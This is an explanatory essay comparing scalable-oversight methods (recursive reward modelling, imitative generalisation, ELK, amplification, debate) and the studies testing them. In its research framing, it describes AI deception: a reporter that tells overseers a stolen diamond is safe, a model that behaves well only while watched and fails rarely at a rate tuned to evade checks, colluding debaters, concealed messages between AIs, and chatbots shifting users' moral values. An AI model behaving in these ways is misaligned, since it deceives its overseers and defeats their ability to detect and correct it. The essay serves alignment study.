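For example, suppose a prompt has 20 words and the language model gives each word a probability of 1 in 20. With 50,000 labelled cases and a δ of 1%, the error on new cases is at most about 2.5 percentage points higher than the error on the labelled ones. A library of a million words would need about 2.3 billion labelled cases for the same guarantee. With fewer cases, the library might still predict well, but this bound would no longer guarantee it.

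The prior in this bound comes from a language model rather than from people, although the mathematics would work with any prior fixed before seeing the data. The more important limit is that the bound covers only new cases from the same pool as the labelled ones. The snow rule for huskies is short and fits D, so the bound would give it an excellent guarantee for more photos of dogs on snow, but none for dogs on grass.

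## In what sense would either method learn human values?

Suppose a town can build a ring road or pay for more buses. An evaluator reads a short summary of each plan and chooses the road because it will save drivers ten minutes. The evaluator switches to the buses after learning that the road will bring lorries past two primary schools and will probably fill with new traffic within five years. A neighbour who drives to work learns the same facts and still wants the road.

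"Learning human values" could mean predicting the evaluator's first choice, predicting the choice they would make if they were well informed, or deciding whether the evaluator's or the neighbour's preference should prevail. Ordinary reward modelling does the first. If 70 out of 100 residents choose the road from the summaries, a reward model learns to score the road higher. If only 40 still choose it after hearing about the side effects, a model trained on those later choices scores the buses higher. Neither result settles whether 60 people who mildly prefer buses should outvote 40 who badly need the road.

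### Informed judgement, for one user

Recursive reward modelling aims to learn the informed choice. One assistant might forecast traffic and another estimate air pollution at the schools. The reward model learns what the evaluator decides after reading both reports. The choice is only as well informed as the assistants make the evaluator, so if no assistant covers noise, the model learns the preferences of someone who doesn't know about it.

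*RLHS* (2025) describes informing the evaluator in another way, by simulating what happens next. Someone asks a chatbot for shopping advice and buys an item, and a model simulates whether the item meets their needs. They rate the chatbot only after seeing the result, because rating the advice immediately can reward a chatbot for raising false hopes. In the town's case, the evaluator would look at simulated traffic five years after the road opened, and the quality of their judgement would depend on the quality of the simulation.

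Leike and colleagues considered only a single user. They used the term "preference payload" for the questions of whose preferences count and when a model should disobey. They set these questions aside, arguing that their approach would work with any ethical outlook or legal framework, given enough feedback.

That is true of the training procedure, since anyone can act as the evaluator. But people still have to choose the evaluator and decide which assistants to build. A council that builds assistants to assess cost and travel time, but none to assess pollution, has already influenced the decision.

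### Facts from the text, values from the reader

To help the town, imitative generalisation might instead use past road schemes and their measured effects as D, and z might explain how traffic responds to new roads. According to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, evaluators need this kind of knowledge because a model could otherwise propose plans that look good but have serious negative consequences.

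Suppose the evaluator values a ring road that stays clear at +10 and one that fills up at −5, with the buses at 0. The value of the road is then

10 × P(stays clear) − 5 × P(fills up)

If the evaluator thinks the road has a 20% chance of filling up, they value it at +7. If reading z raises their estimate to 80%, they value it at −2 and choose the buses. Reading z changes the probabilities, but the +10 and −5 still come from the evaluator. The traffic data could not show that those numbers were wrong, so the neighbour can accept everything in z and still want the road.

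### Writing the values down

However, z could also describe the values themselves. D would then contain pairs of plans and people's choices between them, and z would contain principles such as "prefer the plan that exposes fewer children to traffic". A good z would be a believable account of what people care about and would let a reader predict their choices.

The closest existing method is the one that Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Constitutional AI trains a model using a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts with people's choices between pairs of answers and looks for at most n principles that let a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible. It has five steps:

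1. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that rarely apply or do not help, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

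Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. A language model without any principles already agreed with most of these choices, so principles could add little. As a harder test, the researchers reversed the choices. GPT-4o alone matched 27% of the reversed choices. After reading principles extracted from 65 pairs, it matched 66% on new pairs. With 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles therefore described the data and not just the model's own preferences.

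Reproducing ordinary choices is harder than this contrast suggests. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three datasets with six sets of models. The principles reproduced 64.5% of new choices on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also found that a list of principles does not determine a decision. With the same principles, the language model's overall judgement and a majority vote among the principles agreed on only 73% of pairs. Different models applying the same principle agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with about 81% for one model run repeatedly. Rewriting vague principles helped with the first problem but hardly with the second. If "keep children safe" and "shorten journeys" favour different plans, whoever applies the list has to decide which matters more.

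### Which principles did people mean?

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists of principles can fit the same choices equally well, and a principle that predicts a choice may not be the reason for it. In an example from *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and an evaluator prefers the longer of two polite requests for clarification. The evaluator wrote that the shorter reply seemed dismissive, but from the choice alone, a model might infer that the evaluator likes detail.

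Bell and colleagues therefore extracted principles from evaluators' written reasons, and added principles from a survey about how AI should behave. Of 51 people, 80% preferred the resulting list to one made by the inverse method. The added principles may explain much of this preference, because many participants said they valued safety, ethics or fairness, which came up far more often in the survey answers. Other participants rated the principles one at a time, and showed little preference for those from either list. Even with ten principles, people's opinion of a list was not simply the sum of their opinions of its principles. Bell and colleagues regard the list as a draft for the people affected to discuss and ratify.

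In imitative generalisation, people would also judge whether z is plausible. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested something similar by letting people correct a model's description of their values. Participants made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. Some also saw what the model inferred from each choice, such as a liking for emotional depth, and could keep or remove each inference.

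These corrections made predictions of people's other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate for moral dilemmas but made no detectable difference for films, even though people clearly preferred the corrected summaries. People can evidently prefer a description of their values that predicts their choices no better than the uncorrected one, which is a reason to score z on its fit to D as well as on its plausibility.

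### Preferences that nobody meant to teach

Written principles can also expose patterns in the data that developers would not want a model to learn. Findeis and colleagues tested suspicious principles on about 13,000 choices. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57–58% of the choices it applied to in two of three datasets. In AlpacaEval, a preference for numbered lists predicted 73% of the choices it applied to, although it applied to only 12% of pairs.

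In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched for such patterns without asking a language model to guess people's reasons. They turned the two answers in each comparison into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small network expressed this difference using about four of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how each one affected people's choices after allowing for answer length. Across seven datasets, predictions from the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model's did.

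On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would get 25%), and its other abilities did not suffer. But the voters did tend to prefer answers that didn't refuse, so by reversing their votes, the researchers decided whose preferences should count.

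In another dataset, evaluators were 34 percentage points less likely to choose an answer if it emphasised sustainability. Movva and colleagues think this was because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, not because the evaluators didn't care about it. A reward model trained on these choices might still give a report on the ring road a lower score for discussing pollution, even though pollution is relevant there.

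Some patterns in people's preferences depend on the subject. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined whether American evaluators favoured answers that agreed with the user. When the user had made an invalid factual claim, evaluators chose the more agreeable answer 29.3% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.2% of the time. When the user held a contested view of themselves, evaluators chose the more agreeable answer 20.2% of the time and the less agreeable one 34.5% of the time. A principle like "people prefer agreement" would fit the first case but not the second.

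### Evaluators disagree

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), people who rated the same answer on a five-point scale gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases. The disagreement is milder than this figure suggests, because a 4 and a 5 count as different ratings. If three people each picked 4 or 5 at random, their ratings would differ 75% of the time.

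*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers from 21 language models covered only 41% of this range.

The models' uniformity also limits what anyone can learn from people's choices. If a model offers the town four road schemes and no bus scheme, no one could learn from residents' choices that they wanted buses. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from one model included at least one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

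One response to disagreement is to learn each person's preferences separately. Movva and colleagues found that most evaluators in one dataset preferred bulleted lists but about 18% preferred paragraphs, and a chatbot can give each group the format it prefers. But a town can't build the ring road for only the people who want it. Assistants can explain to residents who would gain and who would lose, but the residents still need a vote, a council or some other way to decide.

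### Help that changes what people want

Evaluators may not have firm preferences for a model to learn. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many then praised the answer they had turned down. Participants saw only one answer while writing their explanations, so the result partly reflects poor memory for unfamiliar text. It makes explanations given afterwards less trustworthy as evidence of values, but it doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary.

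An assistant's suggestions can affect the choices people make. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccines and housing. AI suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and moved their labels strongly towards the AI's. Grading the AI against these labels improved its measured performance. An evaluator's agreement with an assistant is therefore poor evidence that the assistant is right about a matter of judgement.

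Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested deliberate persuasion. Fifty-three people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for stricter standards, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. The researchers infer that participants hadn't noticed the attempt, because they found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

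The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The study is small, and an assistant in recursive reward modelling would not be instructed to persuade, but it could learn to if its training rewarded reports that evaluators found convincing.

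Imitative generalisation offers some protection when z contains facts, because the search doesn't reward z for winning approval of a plan. But an accurate text can still mislead by what it leaves out. If D has no measurements of noise, mentioning noise doesn't improve z's score.

For either method, evaluators could also state their criteria before getting any help, as Wu suggests. A resident might write that children's health matters more than journey times, then read the reports. If the resident later chose the road, the council could check whether a new fact explained the choice or the resident's priorities had shifted.

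It would still have to decide which changes were acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a model for changing them in ways people may not want. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. For example, a rule against ever changing the evaluator's mind would stop the assistant from mentioning the lorries.

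## Could a model still fail to tell people what it knows?

Both methods depend on people learning the facts that matter. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, argued that a model could still give false answers about things it has worked out, even if amplification, debate, recursive reward modelling and imitative generalisation all worked as hoped. They call what a model has worked out but does not show in its ordinary output "latent knowledge".

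### A diamond behind cameras

In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the current camera image and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they would rate highest.

Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place. The predicted video looks perfect, so people approve the actions. But the predictor could hardly have produced that video without representing the screen in some way, and in this sense it knows about the theft.

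More cameras would help only until the AI found actions that fooled all of them. Christiano and colleagues instead add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's internal representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

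| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the top two rows, so they don't distinguish between the reporters. The human simulator has learned to answer a different question from the one people meant to ask, which requires no motive to deceive.

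### What counts as a solution

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, no matter how training shapes the predictor. The method must also be competitive, meaning that it uses only slightly more computation than training the same AI without it.

The researchers test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where the method would produce a bad reporter. The situation can be unlikely, but not contradictory or physically impossible. The breaker has to show that the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a simple question even though the predictor has the information to answer it correctly. The question can't be a puzzle such as whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced.

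### From assistants to imitative generalisation

One idea is to have a trusted person stage thefts and label the results. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the trusted person exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 thinks the diamond is safe. The trusted person knows it was stolen and labels the example accordingly, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong.

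But a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses, and it would get every label right. The reporter would still miss a theft that relied on some effect in the camera's transistors that no person knew about.

AI assistants could teach people about such effects. Christiano and colleagues assume that amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling has produced assistants that investigate the world and honestly explain what they find. Operators could then stage thefts that use the transistor effect and label them correctly. A human simulator would have to simulate these better-informed people to match the labels.

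The breaker replies that gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, keeps any change to the weights that improves prediction, whether or not anyone could explain it. Assistants have to reach the same knowledge through experiments and arguments that people can follow, which could take much more computation. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, might need far less computation to train than a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does.

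Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, explaining everything it learned would take 1,000, and a competitive method can use 110 in total. The ten units left after training are enough to explain 1% of what the predictor learned. Both the people and a reporter that simulates them would miss a theft that relies on the other 99%.

The builder responds with imitative generalisation, which searches directly for the change to people's beliefs that most improves their predictions of the video, rather than relying on assistants to explain the world step by step. If the search is as efficient as gradient descent, people get the best model of the world that the same amount of computation can produce. They can use it to stage more sophisticated thefts and label the results. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that all the method's technical problems have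 been solved.

### When the best model contains no diamond

A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. An ontology mismatch is a difference between an AI's ontology and people's, which means someone has to work out how the things people care about correspond to what the AI represents.

Some mismatches are easy to deal with. If the predictor records what material is at every point in space, a short program can find the diamond and report which room it is in. Christiano and colleagues illustrate a harder case with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells where each cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its neighbours are alive. In their example, people who live in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From how these totals change, they infer that objects exist, including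 one that moves diagonally and adds five to the total of whichever block it is in.

The predictor tracks individual cells instead. Someone who adopted its model could calculate future totals very accurately, but could not say where the diagonal object was without first discovering that it is a particular pattern of five cells.

The background hypothesis z could have the same fault. Its fit to the data depends only on how well it predicts the camera's video, so it might let people predict the video perfectly without mentioning a diamond. People could then say what the camera will show but not whether the diamond is there. Worse, z might use the word "diamond" in a different sense without anyone noticing. The human prior could favour a z that keeps familiar objects, but a slightly better fit could outweigh the prior, as with the snow rule for huskies.

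People would at least have access to the model. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that we live in. Discovering its laws might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the code to familiar objects might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. They still wanted a procedure for recognising the right match in any model, but didn't have one. Their overall plan used imitative generalisation to find the knowledge and relied on solving this problem to make it usable.

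### Favouring the translator

If labels can't separate the two reporters, training might favour the translator for some other reason, such as simplicity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a translator only has to store how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the translator can become more complex than the simulator. In the Game of Life, it has to store the cell pattern of every object, so doubling the number of cells in each object roughly doubles what it has to store, while the simulator's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly.

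Another idea is to reward the reporter for using as little of the predictor's work as possible. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can answer as soon as the theft happens, while the simulator has to wait until it is clear whether the video shows the theft. But if the thief tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal, what people will believe is settled before the diamond's fate. The reward then favours the simulator, which answers "safe" even if the diamond is later stolen.

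In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal won if it survived every counterexample published by then. The Center later described a new counterexample to each main family of proposals.

One winner imagined a thief who raises the screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. A human simulator reports a theft the first nine times and "safe" the tenth, although the tenth theft is almost the same as the ninth. Training could penalise such jumps. However, a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the predictor's internal state but describes a very different world, so the translator's answers would jump too.

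Other entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers help a second AI with some task. But a bad reporter could hide information for that AI in its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its counterexample to the harder versions of this proposal needed an extra pessimistic assumption.

### How much this proves about likely outcomes

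A worst-case counterexample shows only that a method could fail. For the vault to fail in the way described, explaining the predictor's knowledge must take too many resources, the best predictive model must lack a usable concept of the diamond, training must settle on the simulator, and the AI must find a theft that exploits this. The chance of all four is about 6% if each step is 50% likely given the ones before, and about 41% if each is 80% likely. These probabilities are made up, but they show how much the overall chance depends on estimates missing from the argument.

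Christiano and colleagues thought that even simple training on easy questions might produce an honest reporter, because translating what the predictor has already computed may be the most natural way to answer. They called the cost argument "plausible" but thought a builder might refute it. They doubted that an AI would model the world in terms of fundamental physics while people think about solid objects, and worried more about messy ways of modelling it that people have no words for. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

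They looked for a worst-case solution because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. This is a good reason to look for one, but it isn't evidence that ordinary methods will fail. They also describe a more modest hope, close to Leike's, that weaker models whose work people can understand will help solve the harder problem. The argument doesn't rule this out.

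Researchers can describe many of the neurons in today's language models in familiar terms, which is mildly encouraging. But these models learned largely from human writing, so we should expect them to share many human concepts. A model trained mainly on sensor readings might share fewer.

For practical use, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject any action if even one reported tampering. This works if at least one reporter is honest about each theft, and fails if they are all human simulators.

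### A model that behaves well only while people are watching

Separately, a model might have a goal of its own and give good answers only while people are checking. Christiano and colleagues accept that their plan could produce such a model even if everyone carried it out perfectly, because a model can earn a high reward in training and act differently after release. They expect a solution for the diamond to help here as well, since in both cases training has to select an honest model over a dishonest one with the same score. Imitative generalisation might also extract what such a model knows without anyone having to use it.

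Because same-distribution prediction guarantees only average performance, such a model could stay hidden by failing rarely. A commenter on Christiano's original 2020 proposal imagined a network that trains on people's answers to N questions and will then answer 10N more from the same pool. It can't tell training from use, so it gives a disastrous answer at random with probability 1/(10N) each time. The chance of at least one disastrous answer is

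during training: 1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^N ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%

over the next 10N answers: 1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N) ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

An accidental fault with a fixed rate gets easier to find as people check more answers. Checking 10N answers would give a 63% chance of finding it, and checking 30N would give a 95% chance. But a model that could predict the amount of checking could lower its fault rate to match, which would keep the chance of exposure at about 10%.

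Christiano agreed, but replied that without the method people "weren't even in the game", because they couldn't recognise a bad answer if they found one. The method leaves only the ordinary robustness problem, for which he suggested some form of adversarial training. Developers would search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them. This should work when certain questions trigger the failure, but developers would have much less to find if the failure depended on something as arbitrary as a coin toss.

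A later commenter asked how the method could produce a trustworthy prior when the networks it uses start with an untrustworthy prior. A network with a hidden goal might steer the search towards a harmless-looking z that serves this goal. The commenter could see this being avoided only if the network were too weak to do it or interpretability tools were good enough to expose it.

### When correct feedback is enough

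In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of the argument into theorems. They used causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, and different symbols mark chance events, a model's decisions and its reward. In one example, a model reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

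They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is what the model considers most probable. If Y is the fact in question, the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y, given what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = y′, given what the model observes), for every other answer y′

with the probabilities taken from the model's own beliefs. A model that gives sunshine an 80% chance and answers "sunny" is honest even if the day turns out cloudy.

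In suitable environments, if the model has enough information to work out the answer and is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding correct answers then also rewards honest ones. This covers the questions in training, but there are two ways training can still go wrong:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs as well as possible will copy them. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be a person.
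- If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may produce either an honest model or an evaluation simulator.

The first result means that assistants in recursive reward modelling would have to prevent every learnable mistake, not just make mistakes rarer. However, it applies to perfectly optimal models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some but not all of the weaker model's errors.

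The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that training does not select among models that perform equally well, so it doesn't rule out methods that inspect models' internals to select honest ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so their theorems don't cover ontology mismatch, the step that makes imitative generalisation fail in the diamond argument.

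### Experiments on getting knowledge out

Researchers can plant knowledge in a model and then try to recover it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They also trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

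In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice that fitted the user's gender but said it had no information about the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to identify the secret. In two of three settings, the best ways of steering the conversation revealed the secret more than 90% of the time, although in the gender setting a guess would be right half the time. Tools that read internal activity also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret.

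These results show that people can sometimes uncover what a model knows even when it denies knowing it. But the researchers had planted the secrets through brief extra training and could describe them in ordinary words. Neither experiment tests knowledge that people have no concepts for.

Harris and colleagues tried changing the training by telling a model how good its evaluator was. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing, and the prompt indicated how many. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who gave no points for false agreement. The models then falsely agreed about 22% of the time, compared with 48% for models trained without descriptions of the evaluator. Six of the nine training runs worked well, and three hardly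 worked at all.

The truthful answer already earned more whenever s was below 1, so the model had practised with evaluators who favoured the truth and only had to generalise to a stricter one. Telling people about a theft that no evaluator in training could have detected would be a much larger generalisation.

Other methods use no human labels. They look for a set of labels that are consistent with each other according to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task where models are much better than people, whose labels were right only 60% of the time. Prompting a model with those labels did not bring out its full ability. But when the researchers tested the unsupervised method with a secret preference for poems that mention the sun, it could not find the preference, because nothing the model had learned connected the sun with a poem's quality.

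The same limit applies to truth if something else stands out more to the model. When Canavan and colleagues added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The exception was one way of combining many probes. This gives some support to the idea of using many reporters, though combining probes did not reliably solve the problem. Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct labels. They warn that without such labels, as when checking whether an AI is breaking the law in ways people can't notice, a method could fail without anyone knowing until after the harm has occurred.

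## How do the two methods compare with amplification and debate?

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling are all meant to let people supervise work they could not judge alone, and in theory they can handle similar problems. Imitative generalisation has a different purpose, and may need amplification or debate to achieve it.

### Amplification

Amplification trains a model to give the answer that a person would reach with the model's help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe four processes that run at the same time:

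1. A person takes a hard question, puts several smaller questions to copies of the model, X, and uses the replies to write an answer.
2. A second model learns to predict what the person does, both which smaller questions to ask and how to combine the replies.
3. The second model takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without asking any smaller questions.

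At first X's replies are useless, so the person can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to answer those by itself and can then help the person with slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. X doesn't have to follow the person's steps and may learn a faster way to reach the same answer.

The method works as long as a person with several copies of X does better than one copy, even if only slightly. If ten copies together did only 10% better than one, X would still have something better to learn from.

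Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computing puzzles, with a simple program in place of the person. One puzzle is like repeating the same shuffle on 64 cards. X has to work out where a card will be after, say, 40 shuffles. The program splits this into two questions, first where the card will be after 20 shuffles, and then where a card in that position will be after 20 more.

X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but needed about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification called the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because each answer depended on several others being right.

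These puzzles divide neatly into parts. The results don't show whether people can split up messier questions, or whether a model could learn to do it by watching them.

### Debate

In debate, two models compete to convince a judge. The same network can play both sides. Irving and colleagues describe the game as follows:

1. Both models see a question and state an answer. They can give the same one.
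2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the debate and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each model better at winning.

After training, people can use a model's opening answer without running a debate. A reward model can also replace the judge in most training debates.

Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number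 is prime.

A debate can therefore be short even when the full argument is enormous. If a debate has six statements and each has ten options, there are a million possible debates, but the judge reads only one. If both models argue well, its result is evidence about the others.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each digit, and the debaters were search programs that saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images, where a win required beating all nine false digits.

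The liar had to name a digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time. The experiment supports making debaters commit to a claim, but it involved no people or arguments in words.

Irving and colleagues also worried that a judge might reject a true argument because it contradicts something the judge already believes. They were also concerned that a debate follows one line of argument, while some conclusions depend on many weak pieces of evidence together. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

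### One bridge, four methods

Suppose a town wants to know whether a bridge design will stay safe for 100 years. A steel plate at one joint will crack after about 50 million lorries have crossed. The designer assumed 500 lorries a day, so the plate would last about 270 years. But a new port will raise the traffic to 3,000 a day, so it will crack after about 46.

With amplification, an engineer asks copies of the model about the ground, the loads and the life of each joint. One copy replies that the plate will last 270 years. If the engineer thinks to ask whether the traffic figure is current, another copy finds the forecast for the port. The engineer then concludes that the design is unsafe, and the model learns to give that answer directly.

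With debate, one model calls the bridge safe and the other says the plate will crack too soon. The first cites the designer's calculation. The second replies that the calculation uses old traffic figures, and it quotes the page of the forecast that mentions the port. The engineer reads that page and picks the second model as the winner, and both models learn from the result.

With recursive reward modelling, the model being trained writes two safety assessments. Assistants report whether each covers ground conditions, loads and metal fatigue, and one assistant points out that the first assessment relies on old traffic figures. The engineer prefers the second. A reward model learns from this choice, and its scores train the model that writes the assessments.

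Imitative generalisation starts earlier, with the question of how anyone knows the plate will survive 50 million lorries. D might hold inspection records from 40,000 bridges, and z would be a handbook on how bridges wear out. Engineers judge whether the handbook is believable, and a search favours versions that help them predict the condition of bridges in D. The engineers then use the best version and each design's traffic forecast to assess a random sample of new designs, and a network learns to imitate their assessments.

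| | Amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modelling | Imitative generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | How to combine answers to smaller questions | Which model argued better | Which result is better, given the assistants' reports | Whether z is plausible, and what it implies about each case |
| What is split up | The question | The argument, of which the judge sees one branch | The evaluation | The data, which people consider one example at a time |
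| What trains the model | Copying the assisted person's answers | Winning debates | Scores from a reward model | Copying the answers people give using z |
| What must be true | A person with several copies does better than one copy | Refuting a lie is easier than telling one | Judging with help is easier than producing | A readable z can hold what the data teaches, and a search can find it |
| Characteristic failure | Nobody asks the question that matters | Nobody can locate the flaw | No assistant checks something important | z fits the data but misleads people about new cases |

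### Copying an answer or earning a score

In amplification, the engineer could also answer the question "How good is this safety assessment?" by asking the model smaller questions and then giving a rating. Using that rating as a reward turns the process into recursive reward modelling. Leike and colleagues therefore describe their method as amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. Christiano and colleagues had expected many applications to work this way.

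*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name "imitative amplification" for the version of amplification in which the model copies the assisted person's answers. The model is trained only to match the assisted person, although each round gives that person a better helper. A model trained on rewards can go beyond what that person would have produced.

Rewards also encourage a model to exploit the evaluator's mistakes, while a model trained by imitation only copies them. If an assisted engineer misjudges 2% of safety assessments, a perfect imitator will make the same mistakes on about 2% of similar questions.

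### How a critic differs from a debater

In the shortest useful debate, one debater makes a proposal, the other objects, and the judge decides. A critic in recursive reward modelling also raises an objection before the evaluator decides, so it resembles a debater with a single turn. But the critic and the debater can be rewarded differently.

People can train a critic by rating how useful its critiques are, and it can still get a good rating if it honestly reports that it found nothing wrong. A debater assigned to oppose the proposal can't win that way. Irving and colleagues avoid forcing either debater to lie by letting both give the same answer, but each still has to convince the judge that it contributed more.

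The ratings give a critic less reason than a debater to search hard for a hidden flaw. If the evaluator doesn't know about the flaw, "no serious problems" looks like a good critique, whereas a debater who finds it gains by revealing it, because that can win the debate. When the proposal is sound, the critic has better incentives, because a debater might invent a flaw to avoid losing. The judge then depends on the other debater to expose the invention. But a critic's false objection stands unless the evaluator spots the mistake or another assistant answers it.

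Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but the models could then agree on a consistent set of lies. In recursive reward modelling, a critic and the model it checks are not always direct opponents, so a similar problem could arise, especially if both are copies of one network.

Amplification and debate differ in who answers the smaller questions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each one, with no earlier claim to defend. In debate, a model answers them while trying to win the argument about the original question. This competition creates an incentive for the model to mislead, but also for its opponent to find the most damaging question. In amplification, a person, or a model that imitates people, has to think of that question.

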